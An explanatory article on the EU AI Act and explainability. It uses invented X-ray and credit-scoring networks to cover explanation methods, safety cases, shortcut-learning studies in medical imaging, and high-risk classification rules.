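# Explaining the outputs of neural networks in medicine and finance under the EU AI Act

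## Neural networks, explanations and the three kinds of transparency in the AI Act

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a loan application, into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them on past examples until the outputs come close to the known answers. Hospitals use neural networks to read scans, and lenders use them to estimate who will repay a loan. The networks can be accurate, but they are called black boxes because a doctor, a loan officer or a refused applicant cannot find an understandable reason for an output in the arithmetic that produced it.

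EU law nevertheless requires organisations that build and use some of these systems to make the outputs interpretable, and in some cases to explain a decision to the person it affects. The main law is the AI Act, but data protection and consumer credit law add further duties.

Two invented systems illustrate these duties. The first is an X-ray network that a medical device company sells to a hospital. It takes a chest X-ray of about a million pixels and gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of several findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. When a score passes a threshold, the software moves the image to the top of the reading list and colours the area that most influenced the score. A radiologist reads every image and writes the report.

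A bank's own data team built the credit network. It uses 40 facts about an applicant to estimate the probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay) within a year. The bank approves applications below 5 per cent, refuses those above 10 per cent and sends the rest to a loan officer. One applicant uses 90 per cent of her credit card limit and missed one payment last year. The network estimates her probability of default at 14 per cent, so the bank refuses her application.

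### From input to output

A network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output.

A miniature of the credit network, with weights picked by hand, shows the whole process. Let *u* be the share of the card limit in use and *m* the number of missed payments in the past year. Two units, A and B, feed a final sum *z*, and a standard formula turns *z* into a probability *p*:

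- A = max(0, 2*u* + *m* − 1)
- B = max(0, *u* − *m*)
- *z* = A − B − 3.6
- *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

For the refused applicant, *u* is 0.9 and *m* is 1. Unit A comes to 1.8 and unit B to 0, so *z* is −1.8 and *p* is 14 per cent. If she used only half her limit, A would fall to 1 and *p* to 7 per cent.

A second applicant has no missed payments and uses 40 per cent of the limit. Here A is 0, B is 0.4 and the estimate is 1.8 per cent. If this applicant cut card use to 10 per cent, the estimate would rise to 2.4 per cent, even though lower card use reduces the first applicant's estimate. The weights are the same in both cases, so no single weight shows whether heavy card use counts against an applicant. That depends on which units are above zero, which in turn depends on the other inputs.

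With two units, a person can work this out by hand. Each pattern of active and inactive units has its own formula, and two units allow at most four patterns. Each additional unit can at most double that number. The full credit network has two layers of 200 units, with 48,601 weights and constants in total. The X-ray network has about eight million. Its early layers pass small grids of weights across the image and respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine those responses.

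Neural networks are hard to explain partly because many of their units don't stand for anything a radiologist could name. Researchers often find single units that respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same difficulty in the company's language models, whose intermediate results are long lists of numbers that are hard to decode. Anthropic's earlier tools for interpreting these lists produce results that are themselves complex.

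The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives as one reason for the law that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, and so cannot easily judge whether it treated someone unfairly. Secrecy is a separate problem. The bank can print every weight in the credit network and recompute the 14 per cent exactly, but this record of the calculation, some 48,000 numbers long, contains no explanation that the bank could put in a letter.

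### What counts as an explanation

One way to avoid the black box is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that its own rule is the explanation. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) defines a model as interpretable if its structure lets a person understand it without an explanation method applied afterwards. The bank could use a points table that gives 30 points for a missed payment and 20 for card use above 80 per cent, and refuse applicants who reach 45. The refused applicant scores 50, for a missed payment and high card use. The hospital could use a rule that flags an enlarged heart when the heart's width exceeds half the width of the chest.

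A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces after training. The coloured area on the X-ray is an example. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, separates post-hoc explanations from interpretable models in the same way. A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the network, and this causes most of the difficulty in the field. A points table may predict repayment poorly, but it avoids this problem because the table is the model.

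Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, for instance that the network's estimate for the refused applicant would have been 7 per cent had she used half her card limit. A global explanation accounts for how the model behaves in general, for instance that missed payments moved the credit network's estimates more than any other input across last year's applications. People readily treat a local explanation as a global one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whom a bank refuses and advises to raise the balance to $14,000. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she has finished saving two years later. With a complex model, both assumptions may be false, and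 she cannot check them from the explanation.

Fidelity, also called faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Many post-hoc methods fit a surrogate, a simple formula that imitates the network around one case. For these methods, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity as agreement between the surrogate and the network. In the miniature, a surrogate for the refused applicant might be "each ten points of card use add 1.8 percentage points of risk". At 70 per cent of the limit, that rule gives about 10.5 per cent, close to the network's 10.0. The same rule fails for the applicant with no missed payments, whose estimated risk falls as card use rises.

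LIME, a widely used method of this kind, has the compromise built in. As *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) sets it out, LIME picks the simple model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the network, L is the mismatch between *g* and *f* on cases near the one in question, π sets how much each nearby case counts, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. A more complicated *g* could follow the network more closely, but nobody would want to read it. LIME gives up some fidelity on purpose.

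Agreement on outputs is also a limited test of a surrogate, because a surrogate can produce the right output for the wrong reasons. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, reports experiments by Guidotti in which explanation methods that produce rules missed some of the true conditions as the number of inputs grew, and methods that rank inputs left out relevant ones or gave them the wrong weight.

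Nor does fidelity have anything to do with whether the network is right about the patient. Suppose the X-ray network has picked up the habit of scoring images higher when they show a pacemaker. A coloured area over the pacemaker would then be a faithful explanation of a medically worthless inference. (That is a good thing to have. The radiologist can see that something is off.)

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or when the method runs again on the same input. LIME can explain the same input differently from one run to the next because it generates its nearby cases at random. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures how consistent LIME's explanations are by drawing several random sets of neighbours, producing an explanation from each and scoring how well they match, up to a maximum of 1. Stefanowski uses "stability" only for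 similar cases and "identity" for the requirement that identical cases get identical explanations. The hospital's practical worry is that two X-rays of one patient, taken minutes apart, could get nearly equal scores while the method colours an area in the left lung on one and in the right lung on the other. Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good, because a method that coloured the centre of every image would be perfectly stable.

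### The AI Act and its roles

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk, banning a few practices, placing heavy duties on high-risk systems and lighter disclosure duties on some others, and leaving most alone. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to its recitals, delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

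The provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work, and the affected person is the individual the decision is about. For the X-ray network, the provider is the device company, the deployer is the hospital and the affected person is the patient. For the credit network, the bank is both provider and deployer because it built the system for its own use, and the affected person is the loan applicant.

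The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that employees who act under an organisation's instructions are not separate deployers, so the duty falls on the hospital rather than the radiologist. An organisation can be a deployer without technical control over the system, provided it decides to use the system and how to use it. A deployer can also become a provider. In the Commission's example, a company retrains somebody else's generative system and puts the result into service under its own name, which makes it the provider of a new system. A hospital that retrained the X-ray network on its own images and put its own name on it should ask whether it has also become a provider.

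### Three duties under one word

Recital 27 of the AI Act describes transparency in terms taken from non-binding ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. Systems should allow "appropriate traceability and explainability". People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, deployers should know what the system can and cannot do, and affected persons should know their rights. The recital does not say who explainability is for. The binding articles treat these elements separately and specify who each one is for.

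| | Article 50 | Article 13 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who informs | Provider or deployer, depending on the duty | Provider | Deployer |
| Whom | People who meet an AI system or AI-made content | Deployer | Affected person |
| Of what | That AI is involved | How to interpret the output and use it appropriately | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements |
| X-ray network | Almost nothing to do | Device company informs hospital | Depends on the system's legal class |
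| Credit network | Almost nothing to do, unless a chatbot is involved | Bank informs its own lending staff | Bank informs refused applicant |

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, so organisations have encountered it first. It imposes four duties. Providers must design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers must tell people when an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is being used on them, and must label deep fakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

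None of the four duties requires an explanation of an output, so a bank could meet all four without knowing why its network refused an applicant.

They also barely apply to the two example systems. In its guidelines, the European Commission places back-end decision-support tools outside the duty on interactive systems when the user only sees the output and can't interact with it. Even an interactive diagnostic tool is exempt if only trained health professionals use it, because it is obvious to them that they are using AI. Heat maps and boxes on medical images need no marking, and neither does a short string of numbers such as a default probability. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, but the examples fit hospitals and banks closely.

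If the bank adds a chatbot to discuss refusals with applicants, the chatbot must disclose at the start of the conversation that it is an AI system. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough. For financial advice and complaints, the Commission also expects reminders during the conversation. These disclosures concern only the chatbot and do not explain the 14 per cent to the applicant.

The European Commission points out that complying with Article 50 does not replace the Act's other duties. One that is easily confused with it is in Article 26(11), which requires deployers of certain high-risk systems to tell people that such a system helps decide their case. The Commission allows a single notice to cover both duties, but that notice still does not explain the reasons for the decision.

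The other two articles concern the reasons for an output. Under Article 13, providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output. *Recital 72* gives the opacity and complexity of some systems as the reason for this requirement. Under Article 86, some affected persons can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These audiences need different explanations. A radiologist can use a score threshold and a list of known failures, while a refused loan applicant wants to know what counted against her. Günther and colleagues suggest, however, that a deployer could build its answer to the affected person from what the provider supplied under Article 13. In that case, the applicant's explanation can be no more faithful to the network than the one the lending staff received.

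## Why a network that cannot be inspected is hard to prove safe

Before explaining outputs to a radiologist or a loan applicant, the device company and the bank need grounds for thinking that their networks are safe to use. Engineers set these out in a safety case, a document that the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) points out that NHS standards already require a safety case and a hazard log for British health software.

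*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, divides such a case into a claim, the evidence for it and the context in which it holds. For the X-ray network, the claim might be that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 collapsed lungs. The evidence would be its results on X-rays whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed. The context might be adults X-rayed standing up on three named types of scanner.

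The weak step in the safety case is inferring from past results how the network will perform on future patients. With the simple rule that flags an enlarged heart by its width, an engineer can see why it works and predict where it will fail. A heart looks wider when the X-ray beam enters from the front, as it usually does with portable bedside machines, so the safety case has to exclude those images. Nobody can reason this way about the X-ray network. If it relies partly on the look of one manufacturer's images, a new scanner could make it fail, but the company can't discover this by inspecting its eight million weights. The company can list the conditions it tested but can't tell which of them matter.

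### How far testing gets without an explanation

The company can still test the network and count its misses. Suppose the true miss rate is *p*. The chance of getting through *n* collapsed lungs without a miss is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse with 95 per cent confidence, the company needs enough cases that a network this bad would pass at most 5 per cent of the time:

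0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Drug researchers use the same calculation as a rule of thumb. If *n* patients have no harmful events, the upper limit on the risk is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for samples above 30 and warns that there may still be a risk even when no events are observed. One miss raises the number of cases required from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

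The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and sex. To give pacemaker patients the same assurance, the company needs 3,000 of them. If 1 per cent of patients have a pacemaker, a random sample would have to contain about 300,000 patients to include that many. Recruiting pacemaker patients directly is far cheaper, but the company can do this only if it already suspects that pacemakers matter. The lack of an explanation matters most here, because there are countless ways to divide patients into groups and the network's scores don't show which groups are worth testing.

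These totals include only cases in which the failure could happen, so healthy patients don't count towards a claim about missed collapsed lungs. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, used a Spanish test set of 21,770 images, of which 82 showed a collapsed lung. A network that caught all 82 could still have a true miss rate of 3.6 per cent. Only four of the 82 came from one of the two makes of scanner, and a network that caught all four could still have a true miss rate of 53 per cent for that make.

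Test results are a reliable guide only if future patients resemble the test patients. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* describes a network whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of patients. (AUC is the chance that a network scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.) The original result was still correct for the earlier patients, but it did not hold for the newer ones. Possible reasons include vaccination and disease severity.

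### Networks that learned the wrong cue

A network can pass a large test by using a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the disease in the available data but not reliably elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could also tell the two hospitals apart, correctly assigning over 99.9 per cent of the images from both.

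A pneumonia network trained on images from two hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana, though the second figure is rough because the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases. In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on new images from the two hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score rose on images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

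COVID-19 detection was a more extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks using the same method as several published COVID networks. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

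DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps to find out why. The maps often highlighted the image edges and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To check, the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. This multiplied the odds of COVID-19 that the network gave the negative image by about a million, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. That figure comes from one pair of images, but it is hard to explain unless the network was using the letters.

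In the 1990s, researchers on an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. But another system, which extracted readable rules from the same kind of data, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the pattern was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A network that used this pattern to decide on admission would have sent them home.

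The team could have dealt with asthma, for instance by deleting that input, but it dropped the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. They might also have learned that pregnant women were safe to send home, if those women had received prompt care too. Nobody found the asthma pattern inside the networks; the team inferred that they must have learned it because a simpler system had.

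In their 2015 work, Caruana and colleagues trained an interpretable model on the records of 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up one curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared as a single graph that a doctor could delete or redraw. The model also rated chest pain and chronic lung disease as protective, probably for the same reason.

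A held-out test set would not have exposed this, because the test patients with asthma had also gone to intensive care. The pattern improved the predictions and was dangerous only because the hospital meant to change the care it depended on. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict what happens under existing care. The safety case should therefore include the intended use among its conditions, along with the scanner.

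### Current medical models

Many medical models now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks, but shortcuts persist. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) edited normal chest X-rays to add one finding at a time and ran them through four existing models, two of them foundation models. In all four, adding one finding changed the scores for the others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for a hernia. The editing tool often enlarged the heart unintentionally, which accounts for some of the change. Training a new model on edited images removed most of the effect.

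Chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat collapsed lungs, are a well-known shortcut for networks that detect the condition. A network that relies on drains finds patients who are already being treated and least need detection. Pedersen and colleagues cite an older network with an AUC of 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. For MedCLIP, a newer model trained on images and written reports, they measured 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap is much smaller, but the drain labels are doubtful, because three of the five images they inspected by eye contained an unlabelled drain. They also found signs of shortcuts in the model's intermediate layers, and its probabilities were overconfident.

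Networks that read tissue slides also encode which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten, and all of them did so strongly. For all but one, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), researchers could predict the hospital with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy. This doesn't prove that the networks use the information, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes. In one experiment it cites, removing most of the hospital signal cut the AUC for recognising the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the model evidently had enough other information to recognise disease.

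Comparing patients who share the suspected cue gives stronger evidence that a network relies on it. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), Dawood, Branson and colleagues studied networks that predict a tumour's molecular features from slides. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, the networks were just over 80 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for predictions from the tumour grade that pathologists already record. The networks' accuracy fell substantially among tumours of the same grade.

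Models that answer written questions about a scan may not need it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight systems. They then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray, for which the right answer was the opposite. One medical model had answered yes to every question, so the swap changed none of its answers. The four systems that did use the image still kept about half of their previously correct answers, which were now wrong. A model that received only the text scored 55.3 per cent, better than two systems that had the images.

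Larger commercial models show the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. It got 66 per cent right with the pictures and 38 per cent without them, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on only the text of a chest X-ray benchmark. It took first place and beat the radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Newer models may make better use of images, but a hospital couldn't tell that from a higher score on the same benchmark.

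### Why lenders have it harder in some ways

The bank has more test cases than the hospital, but they are worse evidence. If a borrower defaults after the network predicted a 3 per cent chance of default, that doesn't show the network was wrong, so the bank has to check groups of borrowers. Of 1,000 borrowers rated at 3 per cent, about 30 should default, but chance alone could produce anything from 19 to 41.

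The results also come late and incomplete. The network predicts default within a year, so the bank must wait a full year to check this month's decisions. A five-year loan that fails in its fourth year doesn't count as a default in the network's training data. The bank also never learns whether the applicant it refused at 14 per cent would have repaid, so the data can't show which applicants it wrongly refused, although they have the most reason to complain.

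The calculation for the X-ray network also assumed that cases were independent, but borrowers do not default independently of one another. When unemployment rises, many struggle to repay at once. The bank might have records of 300,000 loans from years of steady growth but almost no data on how the network behaves in a recession. If an explanation showed that the network gave great weight to overtime pay, the bank could expect problems in a downturn without waiting for one.

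Some inputs also stand in for traits that the law protects. Suppose the bank removes sex from the network's inputs but keeps occupation, part-time hours and career breaks. Together these can predict sex quite well, just as an X-ray can reveal which hospital took it, and the network may rate women as riskier as a result. Accuracy tests won't reveal this, and a network that does it may even score higher. The bank has to compare its decisions for men and women, which requires the data on sex that it removed from the inputs.

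The asthma pattern can also occur in lending. Suppose a bank phones every customer who misses a payment and offers easier terms, and these customers then default less often than others. A network trained on the results could learn to associate a missed payment with lower risk, but that association would no longer hold if the bank stopped phoning.

### Whether safety needs explanations at all

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never required explanations of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it remains uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, so a careful record of what a treatment does is a better guide than a plausible story about why it works. London would also judge networks by a careful record of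 what they do.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also argue, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), that current explanation methods are too unreliable to justify individual decisions. A coloured patch on an image of a lung shows where the network responded but not what it responded to, so a doctor is likely to assume it was whatever a doctor would have looked for there. Later tests of saliency maps and experiments with clinicians partly support their view. They consider thorough validation, including at other hospitals, a more direct route to safety, but accept explanations as a tool for developers looking for faults.

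Validation has caught serious failures without explaining a model's outputs. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts that when researchers at a large academic centre tested the model, its AUC was 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Explanations can also fail in ways no reader would notice. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), some of the shortcuts models learn are invisible to people, so even an accurate map of the pixels a model relied on might show nothing suspicious. More than 60 per cent of the time, the leading models that Asadi and colleagues tested described images they had not been given, in the same confident detail as real ones.

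Defenders of explanation reply that test data can contain the same misleading cues as training data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the old ones. A network that used those cues to detect COVID would do well on an external test for the wrong reason. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease, and called explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further, arguing that interpretable models should replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes a case study on taking patients off ventilators, where explanations helped to verify safety at several stages of development. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* proposes making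 explanations a routine part of the safety case and hazard log.

The comparison with aspirin is weaker than it looks because good drug trials assign the treatment at random, while most tests of medical networks use old records. A randomised trial would probably have exposed the asthma problem, but only after sending patients with asthma home. Inspecting the readable rule exposed it without putting anyone at risk.

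However, the saliency maps in the COVID study only raised a suspicion, and the proof came from swapping the letters. Lotfinia and colleagues showed without maps that a model was not using the X-ray. Such experiments are a form of validation that tests what a network relies on as well as how often it is right. But somebody has to think of the cue first, and explanations are most useful for suggesting one. A map that highlights a side marker gives the device company something definite to test, but one that highlights the lungs is much weaker evidence, because the network may also be using something the map does not show.

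## Deciding whether a system is high-risk and from what date

Articles 13 and 86 cover only high-risk systems. If the X-ray network is not high-risk, the AI Act does not oblige the device company to help radiologists interpret the network's scores. Likewise, the refused applicant has no right to an explanation under Article 86 if the credit network is not high-risk.

A system can qualify as high-risk by either of two routes, or by both. The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI in products already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The listed-use route, in Article 6(2), covers the uses named in Annex III, such as credit scoring.

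On either route, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider makes the assessment, but the authorities can overrule it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the brochure promotes those uses.

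The Commission published this draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, although SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* found no formal timetable. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. Even the final text will not bind the courts, but a provider that departs from it should expect to explain why.

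### Is it a medical device that needs a notified body?

To qualify as high-risk by the product route, a system must be a product covered by one of the Annex I laws, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. For medical devices, this is a notified body.

Under the Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, software is itself a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. The X-ray network qualifies because the company sells it to detect pneumonia and collapsed lungs. Software that only stores or transmits images is not a medical device.

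The Regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can normally certify class I software themselves, but a notified body must assess anything higher. Rule 11, in the Regulation's Annex VIII, determines the class of most software:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and to III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm.
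- Software that monitors bodily processes belongs in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software belongs in class I.

The X-ray network informs diagnosis, so it is in class IIa at least. Because a collapsed lung can kill, the company and its notified body may well disagree about whether the network belongs in a higher class. The network is high-risk under the AI Act either way, because classes IIa, IIb and III all require a notified body. Having a radiologist read every image doesn't change this, since Rule 11 covers software that only informs a decision. The rule leaves very little diagnostic software in class I, so nearly all diagnostic AI is high-risk under the AI Act.

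### The narrower "safety component"

AI can also qualify as part of a larger device. The European Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The Act has always defined a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but it did not originally define "safety function". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that a part has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI that solely assists users, improves performance or adds convenience does not have a safety function.

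This excludes fewer systems than it seems to, because AI can still be a safety component if its failure would be dangerous. The European Commission gives the example of AI that tunes a household gas appliance to save energy. It is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is not safety. By the same reasoning, AI that adjusts a ventilator's air flow for comfort would be a safety component, but AI that dims the ventilator's screen at night would not.

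The law firm White & Case suggests in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the new definition may justify treating some systems as not high-risk. That could help a company whose AI saves power inside a scanner. It doesn't change the status of the X-ray network, which is itself the product and would be high-risk under any definition of a component.

### Is the use on the Annex III list?

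The entries most relevant to lenders, insurers and hospitals are in point 5 of Annex III. One covers AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness or establishes their credit score, as the credit network does. The bank cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having a loan officer review the results. The European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so oversight does not affect whether the intended use is listed.

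Under the draft, AI that assesses only companies is outside the credit-scoring entry, even when the owner guarantees the loan. AI that only sets interest rates is also outside it, but a single system that assesses applicants and sets their rates is high-risk. A model that only calculates how much capital the bank must hold is outside the entry unless the bank also uses it to assess applicants.

The Commission also excludes travel loans and premium credit cards because it does not consider them essential services. This exclusion is open to challenge because the credit entry itself has no such limit. The Commission derives the limit from the heading of point 5 and from recital 58. The exclusion would rarely help a bank, because the bank would have to show that it intended the network solely for non-essential credit. A network that scores all personal loans would not qualify.

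AI for detecting financial fraud is exempt from the credit entry. The Commission reads this exemption as covering systems whose main purpose is fraud detection, such as a tool that spots forged payslips, even if their results later feed into a credit assessment. As a result, Article 86 does not entitle an applicant who is refused a loan because of a fraud score to an explanation of that score, even though a poor credit score could have led to the same refusal.

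The entry on public benefits has no such exception. It covers AI that public authorities, or bodies acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. The Commission counts a system that flags sickness benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk, because a flag can delay or stop the payment. It also counts AI that allocates scarce hours of home care, and AI that selects women for mammogram invitations if the system judges their eligibility. A system that only identifies people who may need preventive care is outside the entry, provided nobody uses the results to rank or exclude them.

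For insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. The European Commission includes private long-term care insurance and the life cover that lenders sell with mortgages, but not motor or home insurance. It also leaves out claims handling, so AI that works out whether a policy pays for a patient's operation is not high-risk under this entry, although the result may matter more to her than her premium. If the insurer acts for a public authority, the entry on public benefits might still apply.

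The last entry covers AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches ambulances or triages emergency patients. Some triage software is also a medical device. If that software needs a notified body, the Commission applies the product route. Otherwise it applies Annex III, for example to a tool that orders the queue in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment.

It is less clear whether one system can be high-risk under both provisions. The Commission's wording supports either reading, but in recital 18 of the amending law the European Union tells providers of such systems which assessment procedure to follow, so it plainly expects some overlap. In an ordinary radiology department, the X-ray network only reorders a reading list, which is hardly emergency triage. If the company marketed it to emergency departments for deciding which patients doctors see first, Annex III might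 apply as well. The high-risk duties would then start eight months earlier, and patients might gain rights under Article 86, which covers only Annex III systems.

### The exemption, and why profiling removes it

Under Article 6(3), a provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class if it does not materially influence decisions. The system must do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type;
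- improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a report;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing files.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A chatbot that tells a benefits official an applicant's age can be exempt, but not one that answers legal questions about whether the applicant qualifies. The Commission is more lenient with AI that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision, which it exempts as long as the official must also review the relevant information in the reports. But a busy official may read only the summary, so the AI may well decide the case if it omits a diagnosis.

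No system that profiles individuals can use the exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances or reliability. The exemption is for systems that do not affect the substance of a decision, and a judgement about the person concerned usually does. Without this rule, a bank could call its credit score "preparatory" because an employee signs the refusal letter. The credit network profiles people by predicting whether each will repay, so the bank cannot claim the exemption, however little weight its staff give the score.

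A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The product route has no equivalent exemption, so the device company cannot argue that its network performs only a minor task.

### Five systems classified

| System | High-risk? | Reason | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray triage | Yes | A medical device that needs a notified body | 2 August 2028, or 2 December 2027 if it also counts as emergency patient triage |
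| Consumer credit score | Yes | On the Annex III list, and profiling rules out the exemption | 2 December 2027 |
| Card-fraud detection | No | Looks for suspicious payments and does not assess ability to repay | None |
| Health insurance pricing | Yes, if it prices cover for individuals | On the Annex III list, with no exception for fraud features | 2 December 2027 |
| Hospital appointment scheduling | Normally no | Has no medical purpose and does not handle emergencies | None |

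Appointment scheduling needs the most care to classify. The Commission lists it as an example of what falls outside the emergency entry, but it could still be high-risk under other parts of the Act. If the software ranked patients by how ill they seemed, it could be a medical device. If a public hospital used it to decide who was eligible for scarce treatment, the entry on public benefits and healthcare could apply.

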